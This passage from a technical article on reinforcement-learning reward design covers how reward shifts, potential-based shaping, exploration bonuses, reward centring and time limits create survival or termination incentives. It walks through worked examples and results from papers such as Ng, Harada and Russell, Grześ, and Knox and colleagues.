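so a violation scales down the reward on that step and on every later one. The simulated robot itself doesn't reset. It carries on moving and can learn to return within its limits.

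The method depends on the sign of the rewards. If the expected future return is +100, a δ of 0.05 lowers it by 5. If it is −20, the same δ raises it by 1, so the agent has an incentive to violate constraints to escape negative rewards. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative. They say this loses no generality when rewards have a lower bound. They also cite earlier work showing that adding a large enough constant to the rewards makes the learned policy respect the constraints when every violation ends the episode.

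Adding a constant makes the method work, but it also acts as an implicit weight on all the constraints together, changing how much reward the agent will give up to respect them. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a robot can earn 0.6 per step within its limits, or 0.8 per step with a slight violation that gives δ = 0.002. By the formula, the careful gait is worth 59.4 and the careless one 66.0. If 0.5 is added to both rewards, the values become 108.9 and 107.2, so the careful gait is now better.

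*SoloParkour* (2024), which applies the method to climbing and jumping, adds such a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and clips negative totals to zero. The two repairs work well together if the bonus is added before clipping. Steps that would have scored −0.4 and −0.2 then score 0.1 and 0.3, so the agent can still tell them apart.

In simulation on flat ground, CaT earned an average return of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A more complicated constrained method earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8 per cent of the time. Versions that ended the rewards on every violation earned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives a reward, which is plausible with more than 60 constraint terms. Graded probabilities help because an untrained robot needs to earn more for bad behaviour than for worse behaviour.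 Clipping at zero can stall training by removing that difference.

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the trained policies on a real four-legged robot, with ten attempts per obstacle for each of four training seeds. The average success rate on stairs, a slope and a platform was 79 per cent. The robot did worst at climbing stairs sideways, succeeding 42.5 per cent of the time because it often would not step onto them. A version that turned velocity tracking into a constraint succeeded 85 per cent of the time on the sideways stairs, but exceeded the torque limit 1.7 per cent of the time overall, compared with 0.5 per cent for the original. Chane-Sane and colleagues think this version explores unsafe behaviour more readily. The reluctance on the stairs looks much like the halting in front of balance beams, and would be expected if the robot had positive rewards to lose.

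### Crashing as the cheaper way out

In a widely shared story, an artificial wolf in a game learned to kill itself by hitting a boulder. The account is secondhand, from *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, the ChinAI newsletter's translation of a Chinese article that quotes one of the game's designers. Each wolf received +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for hitting a boulder and −0.1 for every second of delay. During the first 20,000 training iterations, the wolves got worse at catching sheep and learned that hitting the boulder lost them fewer points than a long chase.

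The story is plausible given these rewards. A wolf that never catches a sheep loses more than 1 point after ten seconds, so it does better to crash quickly. But a wolf sure of catching a sheep within 110 seconds should hunt, since even a catch at 110 seconds gives 10 − 0.1 × 110 = −1, the same as crashing immediately. If most sheep could be caught in that time, crashing was best only for a wolf that hunted badly, and a wolf that crashes early gets little practice at hunting.

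Designers can avoid this by giving each kind of ending its own reward and checking the order. *Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation with Online Contact-based Geometry Estimation* (2026) trains a four-legged robot to reach a goal with these weights:

| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +400 |
| Running out of time | −40 |
| Getting stuck | −50 |
| Touching something with the body | −10 |
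| Each step | −0.5 |

All of these except the step penalty end the episode. The reward function also has terms for moving and facing towards the goal and a penalty for hitting objects. If we take the five weights at face value and ignore the other terms, a robot with no chance of success loses least by touching something immediately, which loses it 10 points. Suppose instead that it keeps trying for the 100 steps it has left. It loses 50 points in step penalties, then gains 400 if it succeeds or loses another 40 if time runs out. With a chance p of success, trying is worth −50 + 400p − 40(1 − p), which is better than −10 if p is above about 18 per cent. The large reward for success makes trying worthwhile for a competent robot, but a beginner's chance of success could be below 18 per cent.

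In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues collected 19 papers that trained driving agents by reinforcement learning and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the undiscounted return of a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and of one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return.

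An ordering like this can have two causes. The reward for progress over half the route may exceed the collision penalty, or a time penalty may give the parked car a very negative total. Only the second is a termination incentive. The check detects bad orderings from either cause, so the seven failures don't measure how common termination incentives are.

The two functions that passed did poorly on a stricter test. Knox and colleagues asked how often a driver could crash before each reward function would rate staying parked as highly as driving. If a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway, the two are equal when

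G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

If a successful trip is worth 100 and a parked car 0, a collision penalty that brings the crashed trip to −100 gives p = 0.5, so driving is worthwhile even with one crash for every success. Requiring a thousand successes per crash would mean setting the crashed trip's value at −100,000. Even the strictest of the nine functions makes driving worthwhile at about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. These comparisons are rough, since the human rates come from police reports and a multiplier for alcohol, and one of the nine papers concerned a racing game, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

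Designers choose small collision penalties because with a realistic one, an untrained car learns to stay parked, which is correct given how dangerously it drives. Knox and colleagues accept this difficulty but don't think it justifies a permanently lenient reward function. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or raising the collision weight gradually to its true value as the driving improves. All eight teams that described their design process to them said they had adjusted the weights or terms until the agent behaved satisfactorily. A weight chosen that way fits the agent's skill during tuning and may be far too small for a better agent.

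Readers often can't repeat the check from the paper alone, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode. Without knowing those conditions, a reader can't work out what a per-step reward encourages.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers now also ask language models to write reward functions. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 tasks. Nine were small grid worlds in which the agent must, for example, find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The other four involved controlling simulated bodies, including Hopper. A language model (Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main experiments) was given a description of the task and wrote a short program that added rewards to the original ones. The researchers then trained an agent on the combined rewards with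 a standard learning algorithm, usually with ten random seeds.

Wang and colleagues found two recurring types of failure and a rarer third. In *reward flooding*, rewards paid on every step outweigh the reward for finishing. In semantic or interface errors, the program misrepresents the task, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. In the third type, the added rewards were too small to help. The main account gives no counts for the three types, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from flooding.

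Their clearest example of flooding comes from DoorKey-8×8, a key-and-door task on an 8×8 grid. One program gave the agent +0.02 for every forward step, so 50 forward steps added up to 1 point, the most the original task gives for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles, much like the agent in an older shaping experiment that rode its bicycle in circles, and it reached the goal in only about 5 per cent of episodes. A longer episode gives more chances to step forward, so the bonus creates the same survival incentive as a reward shift, although it isn't strictly one because the agent gets no bonus for turning.

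In a second procedure, Wang and colleagues ran a short trial of 500 episodes in the grid worlds, gave the language model the results together with warnings about common failures, and asked for a revision, up to three times. The average success rates on four of the tasks were:

| Task | Original reward | First attempt | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
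| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the last two, the added rewards worsened results regardless of who wrote them. The 58.3 per cent for first attempts on DoorKey is an average of very uneven results, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. When Wang and colleagues trained repeatedly on just one of the programs, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so success on DoorKey depended almost entirely on which reward function the model wrote.

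The gains in the table may not all come from revision, because the first attempts had not received the same warnings. When Wang and colleagues gave both procedures the same guidance and tested three language models on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, none of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Haiku's first attempts on DoorKey rose to 79 per cent, and those of DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 99.5 per cent. Telling the model about reward flooding in advance may therefore account for much of the gain.

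Detecting the problem automatically is harder. Wang and colleagues flagged a program when its average return exceeded 0.5 but its success rate was below 20 per cent. This rule catches an agent that circles for points, but it also flagged every run on Hopper and HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, because those tasks don't define success and the program recorded a success rate of zero. The language model responded to the false alarms by removing useful terms. Even on KeyCorridor, switching the detector off raised success from 71 to 100 per cent, though with only three seeds.

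Wang and colleagues note that a bonus given only once, for example when the agent first picks up the key, doesn't accumulate, so it doesn't make circling attractive. It can still change which policy is best, since an agent may go out of its way to collect it.

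## Shaping rewards in tasks that end

The language model's bonus for forward steps in DoorKey was an attempt at *reward shaping*, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide an agent towards a goal it would rarely find by accident. In a large maze with a single reward at the exit, an untrained agent may wander for thousands of episodes without reward. When it does reach the exit, it still has to learn which of its many moves helped. A designer who knows roughly where the exit is can add rewards that guide the agent there, but the agent may learn to collect those rewards instead of leaving.

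### A bicycle that rode in circles

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Toryn Klassen's lecture on *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It earned reward during the half of each lap that took it towards the goal, then rode back without being punished.

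Klassen's lecture includes a toy version with a row of four states leading to a goal. Every move along the row gives −1, and entering the goal from the last state gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 to each move toward the goal along the row. A step forward and a step back then give 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, the agent can collect unlimited reward by going back and forth. Like the DoorKey bonus, this one creates a survival incentive.

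### Paying for differences in potential

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, such as minus the distance to the goal. The reward for moving from s to s′ then increases by

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the toy example, Klassen gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward now earns an extra 3 and a step back loses an extra 3, so a round trip gives −2, as it did before shaping.

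Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, in tasks with finitely many states and actions, a policy is optimal in the shaped task if and only if it is optimal in the original, whatever potentials the designer chooses. Without discounting, the theorem also requires an absorbing state that gives no further reward and that every policy eventually reaches with probability 1.

The proof uses the Bellman optimality equation. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

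Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max over a′ of (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, and its solution is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the same. The same identity holds for the values of any fixed policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original.

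The theorem has a converse. If an added reward isn't potential-based, it makes a suboptimal policy look best in some tasks. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* qualifies this with "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP", so a designer who knows how the task works may be able to use other bonuses safely.

A good potential approximates the optimal value of each state. If Φ equals that value exactly, every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of zero, and the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Ng and his co-authors tested rougher estimates in a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8. They tried the potential −d/0.8, where d is the distance to the goal, and also half that potential. Shaping sped up learning in a harder version, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order and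 the potential rose with each flag.

### The potential of the last state

Over an episode of N steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^N·Φ(s_N) − γ^(N−1)·Φ(s_(N−1))].

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel, leaving γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to zero as N grows in a task that never ends, if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, but it remains in an episode that ends.

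Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, examined what this does to the optimal policy. If U is the original return, the shaped return is

U + γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't change its starting state s₀, so Φ(s₀) doesn't affect which policy is best. But its actions affect the final state s_N and the episode length N, so γ^N·Φ(s_N) can change which policy is best.

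His example has a state with potential zero and two exits. The first exit gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second. The first exit, though worse in the original task, has the higher shaped reward when 990γ > 100, or when γ exceeds 10/99 (about 0.101). At a typical discount factor of 0.99, the shaped rewards are 990 for the first exit and 109.9 for the second.

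This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a training program that stops at the exit leaves out part of the shaped task. If the exit were an absorbing state with potential Φ, the agent would receive γΦ − Φ on every later step, and these rewards, discounted back to arrival, would total −Φ. For the worthless exit, that total would be −1000, which would cancel the bonus for entering. A constant reward shift fails for the same reason. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c to every reward amounts to shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1).

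Grześ fixes this by setting Φ(s_N) to zero at whatever state ends the trajectory. In the example, the shaped rewards become 0 and 100 again. In general, the agent's last shaping reward is −Φ(s_(N−1)), which cancels the potential it has built up. This terminal correction also applies when a time limit cuts off the episode in an ordinary state. The same state keeps its usual potential in any trajectory that continues past it.

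Grześ notes in his slides on the paper that his doctoral thesis had proposed a different fix, which set the whole shaping reward to zero on the move into the goal. This only moves the problem back one step. Suppose the worthless exit has an anteroom with a potential of 1000, and the good exit has one with a potential of 10. If the last shaping reward is zero, the route to the worthless exit returns 1000γ and the route to the good one returns 10γ + 100γ = 110γ, so the worthless exit is better at any positive γ. If the exits have zero potential instead, leaving the first anteroom gives a shaping reward of −1000 and leaving the second gives −10. The returns are then 0 and 100γ, the same as without shaping.

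Without discounting, terminal states can have a nonzero potential as long as they all have the same one. Shaping then adds the average potential of the states where a policy's episodes end, minus Φ(s₀), so if every possible ending has potential C, every policy gains the same amount. This is why the toy bicycle is safe even though Klassen gives its goal a potential of 9. With discounting, the ending contributes γ^N·C, where N is the number of steps in the episode. For C = 10 and γ = 0.99, this is about 9.0 after 10 steps and 3.7 after 100. A positive C therefore creates a termination incentive, and a negative C creates a survival incentive.

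With several agents, a potential in a terminal state can also create a bad equilibrium. Grześ uses a two-step game with possible outcomes of +10, +9 and −10. Without shaping, the −10 outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because one agent can do better by changing its first action. A large enough potential in the −10 state makes it an equilibrium for both agents to go there.

### When the repair removes the guidance

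Setting the last potential to zero hinders exploration. Suppose the only reward is at a distant goal. An episode that misses the goal then has a return of −Φ(s₀), whether the agent finished beside the goal or never left its starting state. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues argue in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) that an agent can't estimate its distance from the goal by comparing such returns.

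The agent still receives shaping rewards during the episode, so a method that learns from individual steps gets some guidance. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of each action in each state and updates its estimates after every step. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that potential-based shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as adding Φ(s) to its initial estimates. This helps early in learning, but the effect fades as the agent gains experience, and in a large task it may fade before the agent finds the goal.

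Cipollone and colleagues therefore leave the potential in place at the end of an episode and accept that the shaped task may have different optimal policies. To get the potential, they first solve a simplified version of the task. For a robot crossing a building, the simplified version might contain only rooms and the doors between them, and the potential at each position would be the value of its room.

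One way to recover the original optimum is to train two learners side by side. The first receives the shaped rewards and chooses the actions. The second learns from the same actions but with the original rewards, and its policy is the final result. This works with any *off-policy* algorithm, one that can learn about the best policy while a different policy chooses the actions, provided every action keeps some chance of being tried. The second learner then converges to the optimal policy of the original task even if the potential is poor.

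On a map with eight rooms, Cipollone and colleagues' method learned noticeably faster than Grześ's repair with the same potential. Ordinary Q-learning without shaping didn't converge in a reasonable time on that map. When the room model included passages that didn't exist in the building, their method learned more slowly but still reached the right policy.

The bias in these tasks is milder than in Grześ's example. Reaching the goal at step n gives a return of γ^(n−1), and the goal has potential zero. All other potentials are at most 1, so an agent that waits beside the goal until a time limit of T steps gains at most γ^T, which is less than γ^(n−1). Reaching the goal is therefore still better than a near miss if moves are reliable. With arbitrary potentials of up to 1000, this would no longer be guaranteed, and learning to reach the goal would depend entirely on the second learner.

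Grześ found that his own repair removes all the benefit of shaping in R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of the task and plans with it. R-max assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to the highest possible value, which encourages exploration. Its planned trajectories stop at these unknown states, so setting their potential to zero prevents even an excellent potential function from affecting where R-max explores. Grześ proves that unknown states can safely keep any nonnegative potential, as long as true terminal states have zero potential. An earlier analysis required the potential to be at least as high as the true value everywhere, and he traces this stricter condition to an algebra mistake in that analysis.

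### Bonuses for exploring

Many tasks are too complicated for anyone to write down a useful potential. Researchers often use *intrinsic motivation* instead, which adds rewards calculated from the agent's own experience, usually for visiting unfamiliar states. One common method, random network distillation, trains a neural network to predict a fixed random function of what the agent sees. It rewards the agent when the prediction is poor, which usually means that the agent has seen few similar states.

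Exploration bonuses are rarely negative, so they tend to favour longer episodes. They can also leave an agent stuck watching something unpredictable, such as a television showing random images. Because these bonuses depend on the agent's whole history, they don't fit the original potential-based shaping theorem, in which the potential depends only on the state.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, extend the theory to such bonuses. They show that shaping is safe if, at every step t, the expected value of γ^(N−t)·Φ_N − Φ_t doesn't depend on the action taken at t. Setting the last potential to zero is one way to meet this condition. Their method, PBIM, meets it by paying the exploration bonuses as usual and subtracting them all on the last step. If F₀, F₁ and so on are the bonuses, the last one becomes

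−(F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ).

Dividing by powers of γ cancels the discount on the last step, so the total discounted bonus is zero in every episode. The method works for any bonus that depends only on what the agent has already done. It does not work for some rewards for keeping options open, because those depend on future actions.

Although the bonuses and the later penalty always sum to zero, the bonuses help because the agent receives them long before the penalty and takes time to learn that the two cancel. Forbes and colleagues delay the penalty for this reason. But because the bonuses are positive and the penalty is large and negative, the agent may wrongly learn that states near the end of an episode, including the goal, are bad. This creates a survival incentive that lasts until the agent's value estimates become accurate. To reduce it, Forbes and colleagues subtract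 the average bonus from each bonus, which they call normalisation.

Their more general method, GRM, can subtract each bonus after a delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. A delay of zero removes the bonuses, and a delay equal to the episode's length gives PBIM.

The tests of these methods used DoorKey with a limit of 640 steps. On each step, the agent received a bonus of α divided by the number of times it had been in its current square that episode, with separate counts for when it had the key. At α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, an agent one step from the goal loses 0.005 to discounting if it waits one step. If this is its first time in the square, staying raises the count to 2 and earns a bonus of 0.02/2 = 0.01, so waiting is better.

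| Method | Training steps to convergence | Average episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 2.88 million | 60.5 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 million | 51.8 |
| PBIM, not normalised | did not converge | 635.9 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 1.50 million | 37.1 |
| GRM, D = 10, not normalised | 1.17 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 2.62 million | 36.3 |
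| GRM, D = 1, not normalised | did not converge | 634.5 |

The ordinary bonus helped the agent find the goal, but the agent still took long detours. GRM with a delay of 10 removed most of these detours and learned faster. PBIM without normalisation ended with episodes close to the limit, as expected from a survival incentive, but so did the agent with no bonus, which may never have learned the task. PBIM with normalisation has the same optimal policies as the original task in theory, yet after 10 million training steps its episodes were still about 15 steps longer than GRM's. With a smaller bonus and γ = 0.99, the agent no longer gained by waiting beside the goal, and all eight methods converged to an average of between 35 and 38 steps.

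Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, then tried the same methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards and long episodes. PBIM never scored a point. Its final bonus divides the discounted total of the earlier bonuses by γ^(N−1), which becomes tiny in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, over an episode of 1,000 steps, this division multiplies the total by about 23,000. The best version of GRM took each bonus back after one step, but still did worse than ordinary random network distillation.

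GRM did slightly better there without normalisation, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Forbes and colleagues suggest that a bias towards prolonging the episode does less harm in this game because it gives only positive rewards and longer episodes tend to score more. In DoorKey, by contrast, the best policy finishes as quickly as possible.

Another method, PIES, reduces the bonus to zero during training, so the agent finishes training on the original rewards alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent began well, but its score fell sharply as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered. The agent apparently still needed the bonus to keep reaching rewards.

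Forbes and colleagues' new method, ADOPS, doesn't require the bonuses to add up to zero. It keeps separate estimates of the future game reward and the future bonus, and changes the bonus only when it would alter the ranking of an action:

- if the action is worse than the current policy in game rewards, but the bonus would make it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus until it looks slightly worse;
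- if the action is at least as good in game rewards, but the bonuses would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus until it looks equally good.

Different actions can therefore lead to different total bonuses, as long as the best action stays the same. The correction doesn't depend on when the episode ends, so the method also works in tasks that never end and avoids PBIM's deduction for earlier bonuses, which can grow very large.

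The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that never settles on a policy that changing one action would clearly improve. Early in training the estimates are poor, especially in a game where the agent has rarely scored, so a variant called ADOPES phases the correction in gradually. Over 20 runs, ADOPES scored higher than ordinary random network distillation (p = 0.038), and every version of the new method scored higher than PIES, GRM and PBIM. The evidence for an advantage over the uncorrected bonus is modest, since it comes from a single game and several variants, but the failure of the older methods on long episodes is much clearer.

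### The level of the potential

Adding the same number to every potential doesn't change which states the designer prefers, but it changes every shaping reward when γ is below 1. Müller and Kudenko use this to speed up learning. Their shifted potential is Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1) for nonterminal states and zero for terminal ones. This adds b to the reward for each move that continues the episode and b/(1 − γ) to the reward for the move that ends it.

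The shift is meant to match the rewards to the learner's initial value estimates. If Q-learning starts with every estimate at zero and every step gives −1, even a good move lowers the estimate for the chosen action, and the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried. A shift of b = 1 cancels the −1, so whether a move looks good or bad depends on the designer's potential. For other starting estimates Q₀ and step rewards r, the matching shift is b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

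At γ = 0.95 and b = 1, leaving out the rest of the potential, each step before the last gives a reward of 0 and the last step gives −1 + 20 = 19. An episode of N steps returns 19γ^(N−1), compared with −20(1 − γ^N) originally. The difference is 20 for any N, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. During learning, though, the agent receives one large reward for ending the episode instead of a small penalty on every step.

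This caused trouble in Müller and Kudenko's 25×25 grid, where each step gave −1 and a time limit stopped every episode after 250 steps. With the matching shift, the agent learned the task very quickly in some runs. In others, it kept returning to an ordinary square where the time limit had once stopped an episode, because it had received the large ending reward there. None of the other shifts they tried led to the optimal policy within the 250,000 training steps. When only the goal gave a reward, the matching shift worked well.

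The same effect appeared in Cart Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives +1 per step until it fails. Müller and Kudenko based the potential on the pole's angle. Shifts of zero or below helped the agent learn, but it performed very badly with positive shifts. A shift of 1 at γ = 0.99 adds 100 to the reward for letting the pole fall. Keeping the pole upright forever would still return about 200, but an untrained agent receives the 100 within a few steps and hasn't yet learned to earn the 200. In Mountain Car, where the agent must drive out of a valley and receives −1 per step, only shifts of 0 and 1 solved the task reliably, and 1 gave the best policies.

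Even with a well-chosen level, some small improvements don't earn a positive shaping reward. A move that raises a positive potential by δ earns one only if δ is greater than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 100, the move must raise the potential by more than about 1.01. Müller and Kudenko use potentials that grow exponentially, so that equal steps in the original potential receive shaping rewards of the right sign at every level.

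### Potentials that change during training

Cipollone and colleagues learn their potential on a simpler task before using it. A program can also revise the potential while the agent learns, for example by using its latest estimate of each state's value. The sum then collapses only if the agent loses the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on entering. If the program raises a state's potential from 5 to 8 in between, the agent gains 5γ and then loses 8, and the two terms no longer cancel in its return. In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko addressed this by adding time to the potential and using γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent reaches the two states. When the agent leaves a state, the program must subtract the potential it used on entry, even if it has a better estimate by then. The potential at the end of the episode must still be zero.

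*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that change the reward during training, including fixed schedules, potentials based on value estimates, human feedback, intrinsic motivation and rewards from large pretrained models. It classifies them by when the reward changes, what information the change is based on and which guarantees still hold. It distinguishes revising the reward rule from using a fixed rule that gives different rewards in different states. It also separates methods that add to the task's reward from those that replace it.

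The comparison also covers features of modern training software that the classical proofs omit, such as reward normalisation and *replay buffers*, which store past steps so that the agent can reuse them for learning. If the stored rewards come from different versions of a potential, the terms may no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma says that how the speed of reward changes relates to the learner's stability is an unresolved problem.

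## Reward normalisation and time limits in training software

Training code often normalises rewards and limits episode length for practical reasons. Either practice can change which policy is best, even when the reward function itself is unchanged. Normalisation does this when the code subtracts an average b from every reward, which is a reward shift of −b. Time limits have this effect when the code treats an episode that ran out of time as one in which the task was finished.

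### Subtracting the average reward

*Reward centring* means subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, recommend it for continuing tasks, which never end. In these tasks, the value of every state contains the same large constant, r̄/(1 − γ), where r̄ is the policy's average reward per step. The constant doesn't affect which action is best, but the learner must still estimate it.

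In a cycle of three states, A, B and C, moving from A to B earns a reward of 3 and the other two moves earn 0, so the average reward is 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, and an estimation error of 2 per cent is as large as the biggest difference between them. Subtracting the average from each reward changes the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

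The same thing happened in a larger task, in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a limited set of servers. At γ = 0.999, ordinary Q-learning learned values of about 1,434 and performed worse than at lower discount factors. With centring, the values were about 0.5 and performance didn't drop. Naik and colleagues also tested versions of the task with −8, −4, 4 or 8 added to every reward. The best policy is the same in every version, but ordinary Q-learning's learning speed varied greatly between versions, while the centred learner behaved much the same in all of them.

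*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested reward centring with several deep learning algorithms. On simulated bodies, the average gains in reward per step ranged from 8.5 to 158 per cent.

A running average of the rewards measures the policy that chooses the actions, but Q-learning estimates the values of a different policy. An error of k in the average shifts every value by k/(1 − γ). Naik and colleagues therefore adjust the average with the *temporal-difference error*, the difference between a state's current estimate and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

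### Why centring looked unsafe in episodes

Naik and colleagues warn against using their reward-centring method directly in tasks that end. If a grid world gives −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, the average reward is −1, so centring makes every reward zero. All policies are then equally good, including those that never reach the goal.

Without discounting, a policy with expected return J and expected length D earns J/D per step. Once the estimate b has settled at J/D, the policy's centred return is J − bD = 0, and any policy that earns more than b per step has a positive centred return. Centring therefore favours high reward per step over high total reward per episode. For example, an agent that reaches a goal with a reward of 10 in 5 steps earns 2 per step. An exit that gives a reward of 3 on the first step would now have a higher centred return, although it cuts the agent's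 actual return from 10 to 3.

A common precaution is to rescale rewards without subtracting their mean. For example, *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022), a paper on the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm, subtracts the mean from the agent's observations but only divides the rewards by a running standard deviation. The reason, according to a practitioner's notes on uithub, is that shifting rewards affects the agent's "will to live". In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), rescaling rewards more than doubled PPO's average reward on Humanoid, Walker and Hopper, possibly because it brought the rewards closer to the scale of the untrained value estimates.

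Not everyone follows the rule against subtracting the mean. *HEPPO-GAE* (2025), a hardware-efficient version of PPO, standardises rewards with a running mean and standard deviation, and PyTorch's *Debugging RL* guide suggests the same kind of normalisation as an option. Some language-model training also "whitens" its step rewards, which *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes as scaling them to a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the mean in a variable-length task adds a reward shift whose size depends on how well the agent is doing.

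### A correction on the last step

De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, make centring safe by treating it as potential-based shaping. Give every nonterminal state the same potential, b/(1 − γ). The shaping reward for a move between two of these states is

γb/(1 − γ) − b/(1 − γ) = −b,

which is exactly what centring adds. Terminal states need a potential of zero, as in Grześ's repair, so the last move gets

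0 − b/(1 − γ) = −b/(1 − γ)

instead of −b. This is the terminal correction.

To check it, take an episode of L steps. The first L − 1 steps each add −b and the last adds −b/(1 − γ), so with discounting the return changes by

−b(1 + γ + … + γ^(L−2)) − γ^(L−1)·b/(1 − γ)

= −b(1 − γ^(L−1))/(1 − γ) − b·γ^(L−1)/(1 − γ)

= −b/(1 − γ).

The change in return no longer depends on L, so it is the same for every episode and the ranking of policies stays the same. The correction is equivalent to giving a reward of −b at every step in the absorbing state forever, with the whole sum applied on arrival.

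Müller and Kudenko's shifted potential uses the same algebra with the sign reversed. They chose their constant by hand, whereas De Asis and colleagues let the agent learn b. The shaping theorem assumes a fixed potential, so a learned b needs a second argument. De Asis and colleagues write the value of each nonterminal state as V(s) = V′(s) + B, where V′(s) depends on the state and B is the same for all states. Substituting this into the ordinary learning rule shows that V′ is learned as if each ordinary step's reward had changed by −(1 − γ)B and the last step's by −B. With B = b/(1 − γ), these are the same two amounts as before.

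This version also works without discounting, where b/(1 − γ) would mean dividing by zero. At γ = 1, the rewards on ordinary steps don't change and the reward on the last step changes by −B, so the return of every episode that finishes changes by −B.

De Asis and colleagues prove that the estimates converge when the learner evaluates a fixed policy with a linear value function. The proof doesn't cover Q-learning, which keeps changing its policy. It also doesn't cover a plain table of values, although the paper says the linear case includes one. The proof assumes that B adds something the other parameters can't already represent, but raising every entry of a table by 1 has the same effect as raising B by 1. The split between the table and B is therefore not unique, though this does no obvious harm because the values depend only on the sum of the two.

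### A per-step shift without discounting

The γ = 1 version doesn't change the rewards on ordinary steps, so it doesn't correct for a constant added to each of them. Suppose an undiscounted task has a cap of H steps and the code adds c to every reward. An episode of L steps gains cL. If the code also adds c(H − L) to the last reward, the total gain is cH regardless of the episode's length.

In the earlier example with a goal, an exit and a way to stall, c = 1 and a cap of 100 steps made stalling best, with a return of 100 against 15 for reaching the goal and 1 for quitting. The correction adds 95 to the goal's return and 99 to the return from quitting, which raises them to 110 and 100. Stalling still returns 100, so the goal is again ahead by 10.

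This correction works only if the agent can observe how much time is left. Reaching the goal on step 5 now gives an extra reward of 95, and reaching it on step 50 gives an extra 50. If the agent's observations are identical in the two cases, its value estimate will be some average of the two values, and wrong in both cases. The discounted correction, −b/(1 − γ), is the same whichever step the episode ends on, so the agent doesn't need to observe the time left.

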